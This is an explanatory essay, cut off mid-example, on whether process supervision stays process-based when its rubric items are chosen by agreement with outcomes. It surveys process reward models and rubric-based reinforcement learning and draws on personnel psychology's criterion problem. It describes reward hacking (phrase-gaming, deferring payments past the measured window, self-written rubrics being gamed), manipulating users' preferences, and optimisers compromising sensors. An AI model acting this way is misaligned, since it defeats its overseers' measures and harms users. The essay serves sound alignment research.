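# Is process supervision still process supervision when its criteria are validated against outcomes?

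## What process supervision is and what it was meant to avoid

Process supervision is a way of training or overseeing an AI system by judging its reasoning, usually one step at a time. Outcome supervision, its counterpart, judges only the final result. The distinction matters most for language models because they can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a person or another model something to judge besides the answer. The idea appeared in blog posts and informal discussion before Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed was the first experiment on it, reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

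People often choose, weight or keep standards for good reasoning because reasoning that scores well on them tends to end in good results. This practice, called outcome validation, brings results back into process supervision, whose main attraction was that it could do without them. It is fair to ask whether the method is still process supervision after that change.

### A loan application, judged two ways

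Suppose a bank uses a language model to review loan applications, a setting similar to an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The model reads the file, writes a page of reasons and recommends approval or refusal. The bank wants to improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model produces many reviews, each review receives a number called the reward, and training makes the kind of behaviour that received high rewards more likely.

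Under outcome supervision, the model scores 1 if an approved borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults. Refusals are hard to score this way because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Under process supervision, a loan officer scores the model's page of reasons without using the repayment record. The officer checks, for example, whether the model worked out what income is left after existing debts and whether it noticed that the payslips come from two different employers.

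No loan officer can read a million reviews, so developers use substitutes such as a reward model, a second model that learns from a sample of judgments and then scores everything else. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives, because training pushes towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which may not be what people wanted. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final result will be right, while a process reward model learns to score each step.

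The other stand-in is a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, each of which a judge can check independently of the rest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a rubric becomes a reward. Each item has a weight, positive if the item is desirable and negative if it is undesirable, and a language model decides whether the item holds. The reward is the weight of the positive items that hold, plus the weight (sign dropped) of the negative items that do not, divided by the total weight.

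Suppose the bank's rubric has three items: the review calculates income after debts (+3), it names the weakest point in the application (+1), and it mentions the applicant's nationality (−2). A review that does the calculation, doesn't name the weakest point and doesn't mention nationality earns 3 + 2 out of a possible 6, or about 0.83. Whoever chose these weights may well have been looking at repayments when choosing them.

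Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as a system getting a high reward in a way its designer would not want if they understood it. If the bank counts only first-year defaults, a model that recommends loans with no payments due until month thirteen will look perfect. Process supervision promised something narrower than immunity to reward hacking. A model judged on its reasons can still hack the reward by learning which phrases loan officers like.

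### The case for process

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made that promise explicit in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those people build out of "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps" to those developers optimise end to end, looking only at final results.

Their examples of trust in process come mostly from outside AI. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists believe a date for the first stone tools because they can reason about the surrounding sediment, including the magnetic polarity preserved in its iron minerals. In both cases, people trusted the result without first seeing a long run of similar attempts succeed. Their example of an outcome-based system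 is MuZero, a program that learned expert-level Go, chess and shogi without human data. MuZero has a part that looks like a model of the world, but all its parts were trained together to maximise reward, so that part need not represent the world in a way a person could interpret.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring process supervision. The first is that it works where there are no outcomes to learn from. Their examples are forecasting over decades, policy, institutional planning and research on AI alignment itself, where gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Outcome data is plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, so if AI can learn only from outcomes, it will get good at those tasks first. The bank has a mild version of the problem, since a thirty-year mortgage takes thirty years to repay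 in full.

The second reason is that a system cannot game an outcome measure that nobody uses. Developers cannot write down "no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward proxies, which do not fully separate what is good from what seems good. A capable enough optimiser will raise the proxy in whatever way is easiest. Stuhlmüller and Byun think this could eventually include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

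Both reasons depend on the condition stated just before them in the post, "If we don't need to look at outcomes". A bank that selects its rubric by looking at repayments doesn't meet that condition. It also has to wait for the repayments to come in and trust its measure of them. So the original argument does not automatically apply to such a rubric, and anyone claiming the same benefits for it has to show which ones still hold.

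Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between the two ends of the spectrum, and gave three examples. A search engine could judge results by a process that people designed (is the author an expert, is the page trustworthy?), while a very small neural network, fitted to user scores, sets how much each consideration counts. A question-answering system could keep its human-designed stages but learn its search queries from whatever led to highly rated answers, as WebGPT did. A business adviser could imitate actions that looked good to people beforehand, and use a prediction of long-term results only to choose among actions that looked about equally good.

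The search engine relies on outcomes much less than WebGPT does. People choose the factors the search engine considers, and results are used only to set a handful of weights, whereas in WebGPT results determine what counts as a good query. The validated rubric most resembles the search engine, at least when experts write the items before anyone looks at the data.

The post says that if most systems are largely process-based when AI becomes transformative, "with small amounts of outcome-based optimization, we're likely in good shape". It doesn't specify how small, but it does describe how the amount can grow. A developer starts with a meaningful breakdown of the task, tracks an overall metric, and adjusts the parts to raise it until nobody can interpret the parts on their own. One reader replied that anyone running such a system would face strong pressure to do this. Another doubted the premise,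 arguing that a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment may be easier to predict than thousands of lines of human-written code, so scarce human attention should go into specifying the outcome better. That objection has some force for a bank with good repayment data, but much less for a forecast about 2060.

### Four jobs for an outcome

To say that someone "used outcomes" in training is to say rather little, because a result can do at least four jobs.

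It can be the reward. The borrower repays and the model scores a point.

A bank can use known outcomes to label the steps in a model's reviews of borrowers. It takes a half-written review of a borrower whose history it already knows, has the model finish the review twenty times, and counts how many of the twenty reach the right decision. That count becomes the score of the half-written review, which researchers call a Monte Carlo label. The reward now applies to a piece of reasoning, but it is still calculated from final decisions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step is not necessarily correct just because a correct answer can be reached from it.

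Outcome validation uses outcomes to choose the criteria that a model's work is scored on. For example, a bank might want to train a model to review loan applications. Loan officers write forty candidate rubric items, and the bank scores ten thousand old reviews on all of them and keeps the twelve that best track repayment. From then on, the model's reward comes from the rubric alone. Whether a loan is repaid never affects the score of an individual review, but the bank used repayment data to choose what the scorer looks for.

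Outcomes can also serve as a final check that doesn't affect training. The bank trains on reasons only, then looks once at how the loans turned out and records the result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps of mathematical solutions, then compared reward models by how often each one's top-ranked solution had the right final answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that process supervision did better "even when judged by outcomes".

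The last of these jobs can easily become choosing the standards. If the bank dislikes its number and tries another rubric, it is using the check to select a rubric. How much that matters depends on how strong the selection is, and MacDermott's *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a worked example. Suppose a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended, one time in ten. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the others, and that a failing model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer trains directly against the test, training will tend to find that change, so a model that passes is probably still only 10% likely to be aligned. If the developer saves the test for the end, discards failures and starts again, a passing model is 50% likely to be aligned, because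 out of a hundred models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass and so do nine of the ninety others.

MacDermott concludes that validating with a test is different in kind from training on it. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the developer draws fresh models at random, and MacDermott grants that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. One commenter said that the training methods may well succeed or fail together, in which case redrawing helps less. If the bank makes a single pass over forty items that officers wrote in advance, its process looks fairly close to the random draw, but rewriting the rubric every quarter towards whatever raised repayments looks a good deal more like training.

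### Three readings of the question

People have used the term "process supervision" to mean at least three things, and whether it still applies when the criteria are validated against outcomes depends on which meaning is used.

Many researchers use "process supervision" for any supervision that scores the reasoning, wherever the standards came from. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics this way. Their process-level category includes both the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues and Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from final answers. Fan and colleagues use the term even more broadly. They induce the process supervision in their title by rewarding a model only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right. The model also labels each step, but those labels don't affect the reward.

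A second reading concerns what gives the standards their authority. For Stuhlmüller and Byun, the safety of a process-based system comes from people building each component on the basis of arguments that it will do its job well. Uesato and colleagues noted that it is hard to tell from outside whether a person rating intermediate steps is judging the steps directly or "deferring to evaluations of their resulting outcomes". For example, a loan officer might tick "checked the payslips against the bank statements" because unverified income is a poor basis for a loan, or because a chart shows that the item correlates with repayment, and the form would look the same in both cases.

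The third reading concerns the incentives that training creates. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, later changes in their preferences do not raise that action's reward, so training does not favour causing those changes. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, finds the same concern in the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) reconstructs Karnofsky's rule as never passing a training signal back through a period in which the system acts on the world and the consequences play out. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain a method that rewards an action by how useful an overseer expects it to be, and they likewise exclude step rewards "reverse-engineered from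 outcomes".

The readings can classify the same system differently. Chen and colleagues count Monte Carlo labels as process supervision, while Farquhar, Lindner and Shah exclude them from their method. Byrnes imagines a system that thinks for five hours, sealed off from the internet and from people, in a way no human can follow, and then proposes sending an email. Under Karnofsky's version, which Byrnes needed a 7,000-word comment thread to work out, this is still process supervision if the overseers judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. The system is hard to reconcile with a reading that requires human-understandable steps.

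The bank scores only reasons, using the twelve items that survived. A loan officer had an argument for each item when writing it down, but the bank kept these twelve because borrowers repaid. Whether the bank's model could gain anything by influencing repayments depends on when the bank settled the list and whether it plans to revise it.

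## How outcomes get into the standards for reasoning

The bank kept twelve items because they tracked repayment. Researchers have built several other ways to let results shape the standards, mostly in mathematics and software, where a result arrives in seconds rather than decades. Some of these methods use the result to change the score of a particular piece of reasoning, while others use it only to change the rule that scores all later reasoning.

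### Labels from finished solutions

Paying people to judge single steps is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided the expense by defining a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which a computer can estimate. The estimate is the Monte Carlo label, applied here to maths problems. A second model, the completer, finishes a partial solution N times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. Write c = 1 for a completion that reaches the known answer and c = 0 for one that doesn't. The step can then receive either of two labels:

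- hard label = max(c₁, c₂, …, c_N), which is 1 if any completion succeeds
- soft label = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N, the share of completions that succeed

Wang and colleagues ran eight completions per step. If three of the eight reach the correct answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. If only one does, the hard label is still 1, but the soft label is 0.125. They then trained a process reward model on the labelled steps. The model scores the steps of new solutions without finishing them or knowing the answer.

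Wang and colleagues checked the labels by judging 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four completions, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time, but agreement fell as the number of completions rose. If a completer had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the right answer after a bad step, that step would be labeled good about 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgments as completions increased, though reward models trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

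A Monte Carlo label also depends on which model finishes the solution, because a strong completer can recover from a mistake and a weak one can fail after a good step. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer trained without the test questions gave markedly worse ones. If the bank labelled half-written loan reviews this way, a review with a bad error could score well because the model tends to correct the error later.

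Labelling steps by sampling completions takes a lot of computing. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that a ten-step solution with eight completions per step needs 80 extra solutions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, skip the completions and give every step the label of the final answer. They admit that this mislabels many steps, so their model divides its probability for each step between "right", "wrong" and a "buffer". When the final answer is correct, training pushes the sum of "right" and "buffer" towards 1, so the model can stay undecided about a doubtful step. To keep the model from putting everything in the buffer and learning nothing, they ignore the buffer at random.

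### Step scores from a model trained on final answers

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores without labelling steps at all. They use two language models, one in training (π_θ) and one frozen for reference (π_ref), and define the reward of a whole solution y as

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a constant. Training raises this number for solutions that end in the right answer and lowers it for the rest. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

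r_t = β log [π_θ(step t | earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | earlier steps)]

A step scores above zero if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The training data consisted of whole solutions marked right or wrong, with no labels for individual steps.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over every way the reference model might finish the solution. This value lies between the soft label and the hard label, and moves toward the hard label as β gets smaller. Suppose the three successful completions from earlier have a reward of 1 and the five failures a reward of 0. With β = 1 the running total is about 0.50. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, it is about 0.95. Real rewards are not all ones and zeros, but for rewards of this size, β = 0.05 gives a total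 close to the hard label, which records whether any continuation works.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve their model, perhaps because those labels came from final answers too. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, class both this method and FreePRM as "implicit" process reward models, which infer step rewards from weaker signals. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) uses an even broader definition, which includes any function that divides a solution into steps and assigns a number to each. An outcome reward model is then a "trivial" process reward model with a single step. The bank's system is still process supervision under this definition, but the definition also covers nearly every other system.

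### Items from comparing attempts

The standards described so far are numbers inside a model, and nobody can read them. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, October 2026) used results to produce written standards. Its system supervises an AI agent that enters competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants build predictive models and a leaderboard ranks their submissions.

Naik and colleagues began with 190 old attempts, five at each of 38 fairly easy competitions. For each attempt, they gave a language model the agent's record of its work, the files it had left behind, and whether the attempt ranked in the top or bottom quarter of attempts at the same competition. They ranked attempts within each competition so that an easy one would not make every habit look good. The model then listed the behaviours that had plausibly led to the result, with quotations as evidence.

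This produced 906 behaviours, of which 564 were faults. Naik and colleagues kept only the good behaviours of top attempts and the faults of bottom attempts, 519 in all. A single model call then grouped these into 17 items. A typical item is to compare the first working baseline with at least one stronger family of models. Two more items, about progress across attempts, brought the list to 19.

The 387 excluded behaviours include good work in attempts that finished badly and faults in attempts that finished well. These cases could have shown that a habit has little to do with the result. Naik and colleagues wanted the behaviours that explain the gap in scores. Selecting for those is reasonable for writing useful advice but is a poor way to test whether each habit matters.

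During supervision, neither the agent nor its supervisor sees a Kaggle score. The supervisor is itself an agent that can run code, and every ten or twenty turns it reports which relevant items the work fails. In one competition on recognising spoken commands, a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, and the agent answered "unknown" for all 158,538 clips. Its record of work showed no error. The supervisor noticed that every clip had identical predicted probabilities and traced the fault to the path. The reason for checking the submission file is clear without leaderboard scores.

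With the 19 items frozen, supervision raised the agent's best result by 6.3 percentile points on 54 harder competitions that had not been used to write the items, compared with 6.5 points on the 38 original competitions. This is decent evidence that the items are useful beyond the original set, although both gains were measured by leaderboard rank.

The full system also lets the supervisor add, revise and retire items for each competition. Over four sets of runs, the supervisor added 177 items, revised one and retired none. Since it never sees a score, it has little basis for deciding which additions help. The finished list therefore mixes items that came from results with items from the supervisor's own judgment.

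*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) looks similar but does not use outcomes. It compares an expert's answer to an open-ended question, such as a medical one, with answers from the model in training. Each rubric item's score is the expert answer's score on that item minus the average score of the model's answers, with a penalty if repeated scoring is unstable. If the expert's answer gets 0.9 and the model's answers average 0.4, the item scores 0.5. The best items in each category go into a memory, which a frozen model uses to write new rubrics.

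Xu and colleagues then train the answering model against the current rubrics, sample new answers and repeat the comparison. Once the model has learned to satisfy an item, that item no longer separates its answers from the expert's, and other items can take its place. The items' authority comes from the expert, since nobody checks whether a patient recovered, and they may reflect the expert's phrasing as well as the medical content.

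### Items kept because they agree with something

A developer with many candidate items needs a way to choose among them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, start from pairs of answers with the better one marked. A model writes items to explain the preference, and a judge applies them to the pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the items, up to ten times. They then separately select items that differ as much as possible in meaning, without using the preferences again. Seventy pairs were enough to produce about sixty items.

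Xie and colleagues also propose ways to examine the finished items on pairs they had held back. Two of the measures are:

- precision = (pairs where the item favours the preferred answer) / (pairs where it favours either answer)
- contribution = (accuracy of the full set) − (accuracy of the set without the item)

Suppose an item is neutral on 120 of 200 pairs and favours the preferred answer in 60 of the other 80. Its precision is 0.75, but its contribution could still be zero if another item already decides those pairs correctly. Xie and colleagues use these measures to describe their set after choosing it. Using contribution to choose the items would risk discarding both of two sound items that overlap, because they can each have a contribution of zero.

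A preference also differs from a realized outcome. A loan officer can prefer one review to another without knowing who will repay. Nor does the preference have to come from a person. Xie and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from human preferences (84.6% with their smallest judge) as from preferences based on GPT-4's scores (84.4%).

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also don't use preferences. For each task they collect five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, and a verifier judges every answer against every item three times. An item's "strong–weak edge" is its pass rate on the stronger model's answers minus its pass rate on the weaker model's. An item that passes 12 of 15 judgments for the stronger model and 3 of 9 for the weaker one has an edge of about 0.47. Tkachenko and colleagues delete items with an edge below −0.10, along with any that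 a model flags as easy to satisfy with an evasive or weak answer.

An item survives the edge test if both models pass it equally often. An item about length also survives if the stronger model simply writes longer answers. The method treats the model's name as a sign of an answer's quality, but Tkachenko and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee the stronger model's answer is better.

In *Co-ReAct*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write rubrics that guide a research agent's next action. A panel of several language models ranks four possible actions before the agent carries any of them out. The rubric writer's main reward is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the rubric's ordering and the panel's, so the reward ranges from 0 for a reversed order to 1 for perfect agreement. The panel's ranking, which the paper calls an "expert consensus", reflects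 the models' collective judgment of which actions look promising.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) again uses realized outcomes, and its method is the closest to the bank's. One model both solves maths problems and writes rubric items about how to reason, such as avoiding tangents. It attempts each problem several times, and an item counts only if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the right answer across those attempts. The model earns one reward for meeting the items that count and another for the share of the items it wrote that count.

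With small samples, this filter can let irrelevant items through. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, and an item holds in three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. The correlation is 0.5, so the item counts. But an irrelevant item that holds in four of the eight attempts would pass the threshold about 24% of the time by chance. This is much less of a problem for the bank, which has ten thousand old reviews.

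In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained the model on the items alone. Its accuracy still rose, whereas random rewards produced no improvement and then a sudden drop. They present this as learning without any outcome reward. The reward formula did leave out outcomes, but the correct answers had already determined which items counted for the same attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from outcome information passed through a list of items, but not whether the items would have worked without that information.

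### A rubric fixed before the attempt

Sheng and colleagues' filter picks items after the attempts are finished. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues have the model commit itself first. Their method, SERA, trains an agent that splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to a fresh copy of itself. A program can check the final task, but the agent invents the subtasks as it works, so they have no answer key.

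Before handing over a subtask, the parent copy of the model writes a short list of success criteria, with weights that add up to 1. The system then freezes the list. Once the child copy has finished, another copy judges whether the child completed the subtask and scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The subtask's score is the weighted sum of these scores, or zero if the child did not complete it. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and criterion scores of 1 and 0.5, a completed subtask earns 0.85.

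Freezing the list stops the parent from fitting the items to work it has already seen, and it also matters for the incentives that training creates. But a list written in advance can still be a bad list, so Lyu and colleagues train the model to write better ones. At the moment of delegation they clone the state of the environment and run the same subtask several times. One run continues the real task, and the others exist only to train the rubric writer. A verifier marks each run as a success or a failure, and the frozen rubric scores each run. For every pair made up of a success i and a failure j, the loss is

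max(0, δ − s_i + s_j)

where s is the rubric score and δ is a margin. The rubric's reward is minus the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the margin is 0.2, two successful runs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed runs score 0.5 and 0.3. Only the pair 0.6 and 0.5 falls short of the margin, by 0.1, so the average loss over the four pairs is 0.025. If the first failed run scored 0.8 instead, the average loss would be 0.125. When all the runs succeed or all fail, there are no pairs to compare and training skips the group. The rubric only has to rank runs of the same subtask correctly, so it doesn't matter if some subtasks are much harder than others.

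Lyu and colleagues do not train rubric writing on the reward for the final task, although it would have been the most convenient signal, because the same weights write the rubrics and do the work. If the final reward trained both, they argue, the two could adapt to each other, and rubric scores could rise while the work stayed the same. They still use the final reward to train the top-level agent and to train delegation. When the whole task succeeds, each handover earns credit for the share of the smallest subtasks that fell under it.

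Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on two text games. In TextCraft-Synth, an agent crafts objects from recipes, and a program can check every subtask. TextWorld-Sync requires several agents to coordinate, and a language model judges the subtasks. They compared SERA with Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), an earlier method that gives each subtask a pass or a fail. The table shows the percentage of whole tasks solved, which a program checked in both games.

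| Version | Reward for subtasks | Rubric writing trained? | Delegation rewarded? | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | Pass or fail | No | No | 68.93 | 51.93 |
| RAO with rubric training | Pass or fail | Yes | No | 72.47 | 45.62 |
| SERA, untrained rubrics | Rubric score | No | No | 72.26 | 51.10 |
| SERA, trained rubrics | Rubric score | Yes | No | 74.84 | 60.26 |
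| Full SERA | Rubric score | Yes | Yes | 74.31 | 65.07 |

The full method beats RAO by 5.38 points on the first game and 13.14 on the second. Lyu and colleagues credit most of this to training the rubrics against verified outcomes. That explanation fits the results on TextWorld-Sync, where untrained rubrics did slightly worse than plain pass-or-fail scores and training them added 9.16 points. On TextCraft-Synth, untrained rubrics gained 3.33 points over RAO, and training added only 2.58 more. A good part of the benefit there came from having a graded score, before any outcome had shaped the rubrics.

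Other ablations on TextCraft-Synth show what the ranking contributes. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that spread the scores of different runs far apart, regardless of which runs scored highest, success fell from 74.84% to 65.77%. A rubric that ranks every failure above every success can have as wide a spread as a good one. Using one untrained rubric for all subtasks gave 67.77%, compared with 72.26% for a new one each time. An outside frontier model that both wrote and scored the rubrics reached 73.10%, too close to the trained 74.84% for three runs of each to show which is better.

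All these results come from one small model with four billion parameters. On TextWorld-Sync, a "verified" success is one that the language-model judge accepted, so the rubrics came to rank runs the way that judge did. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model which writes and applies its own rubrics could learn to game them.

### Where the result lands

In these methods, people supply answers, preferences or leaderboards, and models write the items. None of the methods requires a person to decide whether an item is a sound reason to think the work is good. The bank's forty candidates, by contrast, began as arguments that loan officers were willing to make.

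| Route | What stands for success | Does it touch the single case? | Does a person review the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels (Wang and colleagues) | Correct final answers | Yes, every training label; new solutions meet only the trained model | No |
| Step scores from final answers (Yuan and colleagues) | Correct final answers | Yes, every training solution; new solutions meet only the trained model | No, and there is no text to review |
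| Contrasted attempts (Naik and colleagues) | Leaderboard rank | No, only the general list | Not required, but the items are readable |
| Contrast with experts (Xu and colleagues) | An expert's answer | No, only the memory of items | Experts supply answers, not items |
| Agreement with preferences (Xie and colleagues) | A marked preference | No, only the general list | People may supply preferences, not items |
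| Strong–weak edge (Tkachenko and colleagues) | Which model wrote the answer | No, only the rubric for that task | Optional |
| Correlation with correctness (Sheng and colleagues) | Correct final answers | Yes, the attempts help choose the items that score them | No |
| Ranking successes above failures (Lyu and colleagues) | Verified success at a subtask | No, only how the model writes later rubrics | No |
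| The bank's twelve items | Repayment | No, only the general list | Yes, loan officers wrote the candidates |

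## What agreement with an outcome measures: contamination and deficiency

Repayment and leaderboard rank both stand in for something people care about more. A bank wants to lend well, and it counts missed payments because those are in its records. When it keeps the rubric items that agree with repayment, it assumes that repayment separates good reviews from bad ones. Personnel psychologists, who build and check the tests employers use to choose staff, call this kind of assumption the criterion problem and have argued about it for most of a century.

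### Sales figures and the ultimate criterion

To find out whether a hiring test works, an employer gives it to a group of workers, measures how well each of them does the job, and correlates the two. The measure of job performance is called the criterion measure. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, traces the neglect of criterion measures to the field's beginnings. Early in the twentieth century, employers faced high accident rates and staff turnover, so what to measure seemed obvious, and researchers concentrated on finding tests that predicted it. By mid-century, psychologists had run hundreds of these studies and had taken far more care over the tests than over the criterion measures. Gottfredson quotes the researcher Wherry, who said in 1957, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully".

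Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists treated validation almost as a trade mark but gave little systematic thought to how they built the criterion. A year earlier, Thorndike had used the term "ultimate criterion" for what these measures approximate. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), a study of testing in the US armed forces, repeats the term, which means everything that a given kind of selection or training is finally supposed to achieve. Nobody can look this up directly. The bank's ultimate criterion might be lending that pays over the whole life of the loan and leaves borrowers better off. Its actual criterion measure might be whether the borrower missed a payment in the first year.

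An employer can check a test against a criterion measure, but as Gottfredson points out, there is generally no further standard for checking the criterion measure itself. People have to argue for it by showing that it captures the kind of performance they had in mind and that this kind of performance serves the organisation's goals. A bank could record every missed payment perfectly without showing either of these things.

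Even sales figures, which look objective, can be contaminated. *Criteria of Vocational Success*, a chapter of a 1926 handbook on employment psychology, describes ranking salesmen by how much they sold and warns researchers to keep extraneous factors out of the criterion. Territory is an obvious one. A mediocre salesman in a rich district can outsell a good one in a poor district, so the part of the figure that reflects the district is contamination. Gottfredson reports that critics faulted sales volume for this and for covering only part of the job.

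The figure's deficiency is what it leaves out, including honest dealing. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, retells a case from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sold credit reports. Its salespeople earned a commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced millions of dollars in lawsuits over allegations that salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to get them to buy more. In the sales figures, a subscription sold this way would look the same as one sold honestly.

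The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, in SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, lists four kinds of bias, adapted from Brogden and Taylor:

- **Deficiency:** the criterion omits something that belongs in it.
- **Contamination:** the criterion includes something that doesn't belong in it.
- **Scale unit bias:** equal steps on the scale don't stand for equal differences. Going from 10 sales to 20 in an empty district may be harder than going from 110 to 120 in a busy one.
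- **Distortion:** the criterion combines the right elements with the wrong weights, as when a manager counts both sales and complaints but gives complaints almost no weight.

Contamination can also come from the test itself. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates a worker's decisions after learning that the worker got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating will tend to agree with the test whether or not the worker decides well. The same could happen at the bank if staff read the old reviews before deciding which late payments to overlook.

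How much contamination and deficiency matter depends on which tests the employer is comparing. Following Brogden and Taylor, the National Research Council explains that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the tests, and that deficiency is most serious when the missing part of the job is related to what the tests measure. The armed forces had long validated their aptitude tests against grades in military training, partly because the grades were available. (The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) advises against choosing a criterion for convenience.) Training grades came largely from written tests, so they depended more on verbal ability than the job did, and they could leave out the handling of equipment. Validating against such grades would overstate how well a verbal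 test predicts performance on the job and understate how well a test of manual skill does.

The National Research Council also gives figures for Marine Corps riflemen that show how much the choice of criterion can matter. Scores on a general aptitude test correlated 0.51 with performance at land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire. The rifle scores were fairly unreliable, which lowers any correlation, but an advanced tactics task with the same reliability (0.45) correlated 0.32 with aptitude. The aptitude test would look very useful if judged by navigation alone, but of little use if judged by shooting alone. Shooting counted for 25% of the overall performance score, so whoever set that weight also influenced how good the aptitude test looked.

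### When no measure can be the final standard

If every criterion measure is flawed, any better one we find to check it against will need checking too. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for this search. They propose a different kind of evidence for cases where "no criterion or universe of content is accepted as entirely adequate". A psychologist postulates an attribute, called a construct, works out what should be true of people who have it, and checks many of these predictions without treating any single measure as decisive.

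In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure have "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one rather easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If several tests and the psychiatrist all agree, Cronbach and Meehl conclude that they share some common factor. The agreement gives no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard for judging the tests.

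They also show how further evidence can help decide between two explanations of a correlation. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly people think under painful electric shock, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition then becomes a poor explanation. The correlations near zero are as important as the high ones. Psychologists later made this idea systematic in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

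Cronbach and Meehl are also wary of agreement that is too close. Test makers first chose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children passed them more often. But an item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect, because it would measure little except age.

Cronbach and Meehl's account also contains the best case for outcome validation. People first formed the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. The mercury thermometer gained credibility by roughly agreeing with touch, then turned out to be better than touch. Different observers got the same readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands. Similarly, the Binet intelligence scale survived at first because its scores agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, they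 write, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgment. Cronbach and Meehl call this improvement on the original standard the "bootstraps" effect and consider it legitimate.

So a bank could start with repayment and reasonably come to trust its rubric more than repayment. But people came to trust the thermometer over touch because of evidence that did not depend on touch. If the bank knows only that an item agrees with repayment, trusting the item over repayment whenever the two disagree would protect a bad item as well as a good one.

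### Three items and one outcome

A small model shows how contamination and deficiency can lead validation to the wrong items. Suppose reviews of loan applications differ in three ways:

- Q is sound reasoning that also helps the result, such as working out what income is left after existing debts.
- H is whatever raises the measured result without being sound, such as pushing most of the payments into the second year.
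- D is soundness that never shows in the result, such as asking whether the loan will leave the borrower better off. A borrower who repays by selling the car still counts as a success.

Q, H and D are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The bank's outcome is first-year repayment, expressed as a score:

Y = 0.6Q + 0.6H + noise

The noise covers everything else, such as illness and the state of the economy. The bank has three candidate rubric items:

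- A = 0.8Q + noise (the review works out income after debts)
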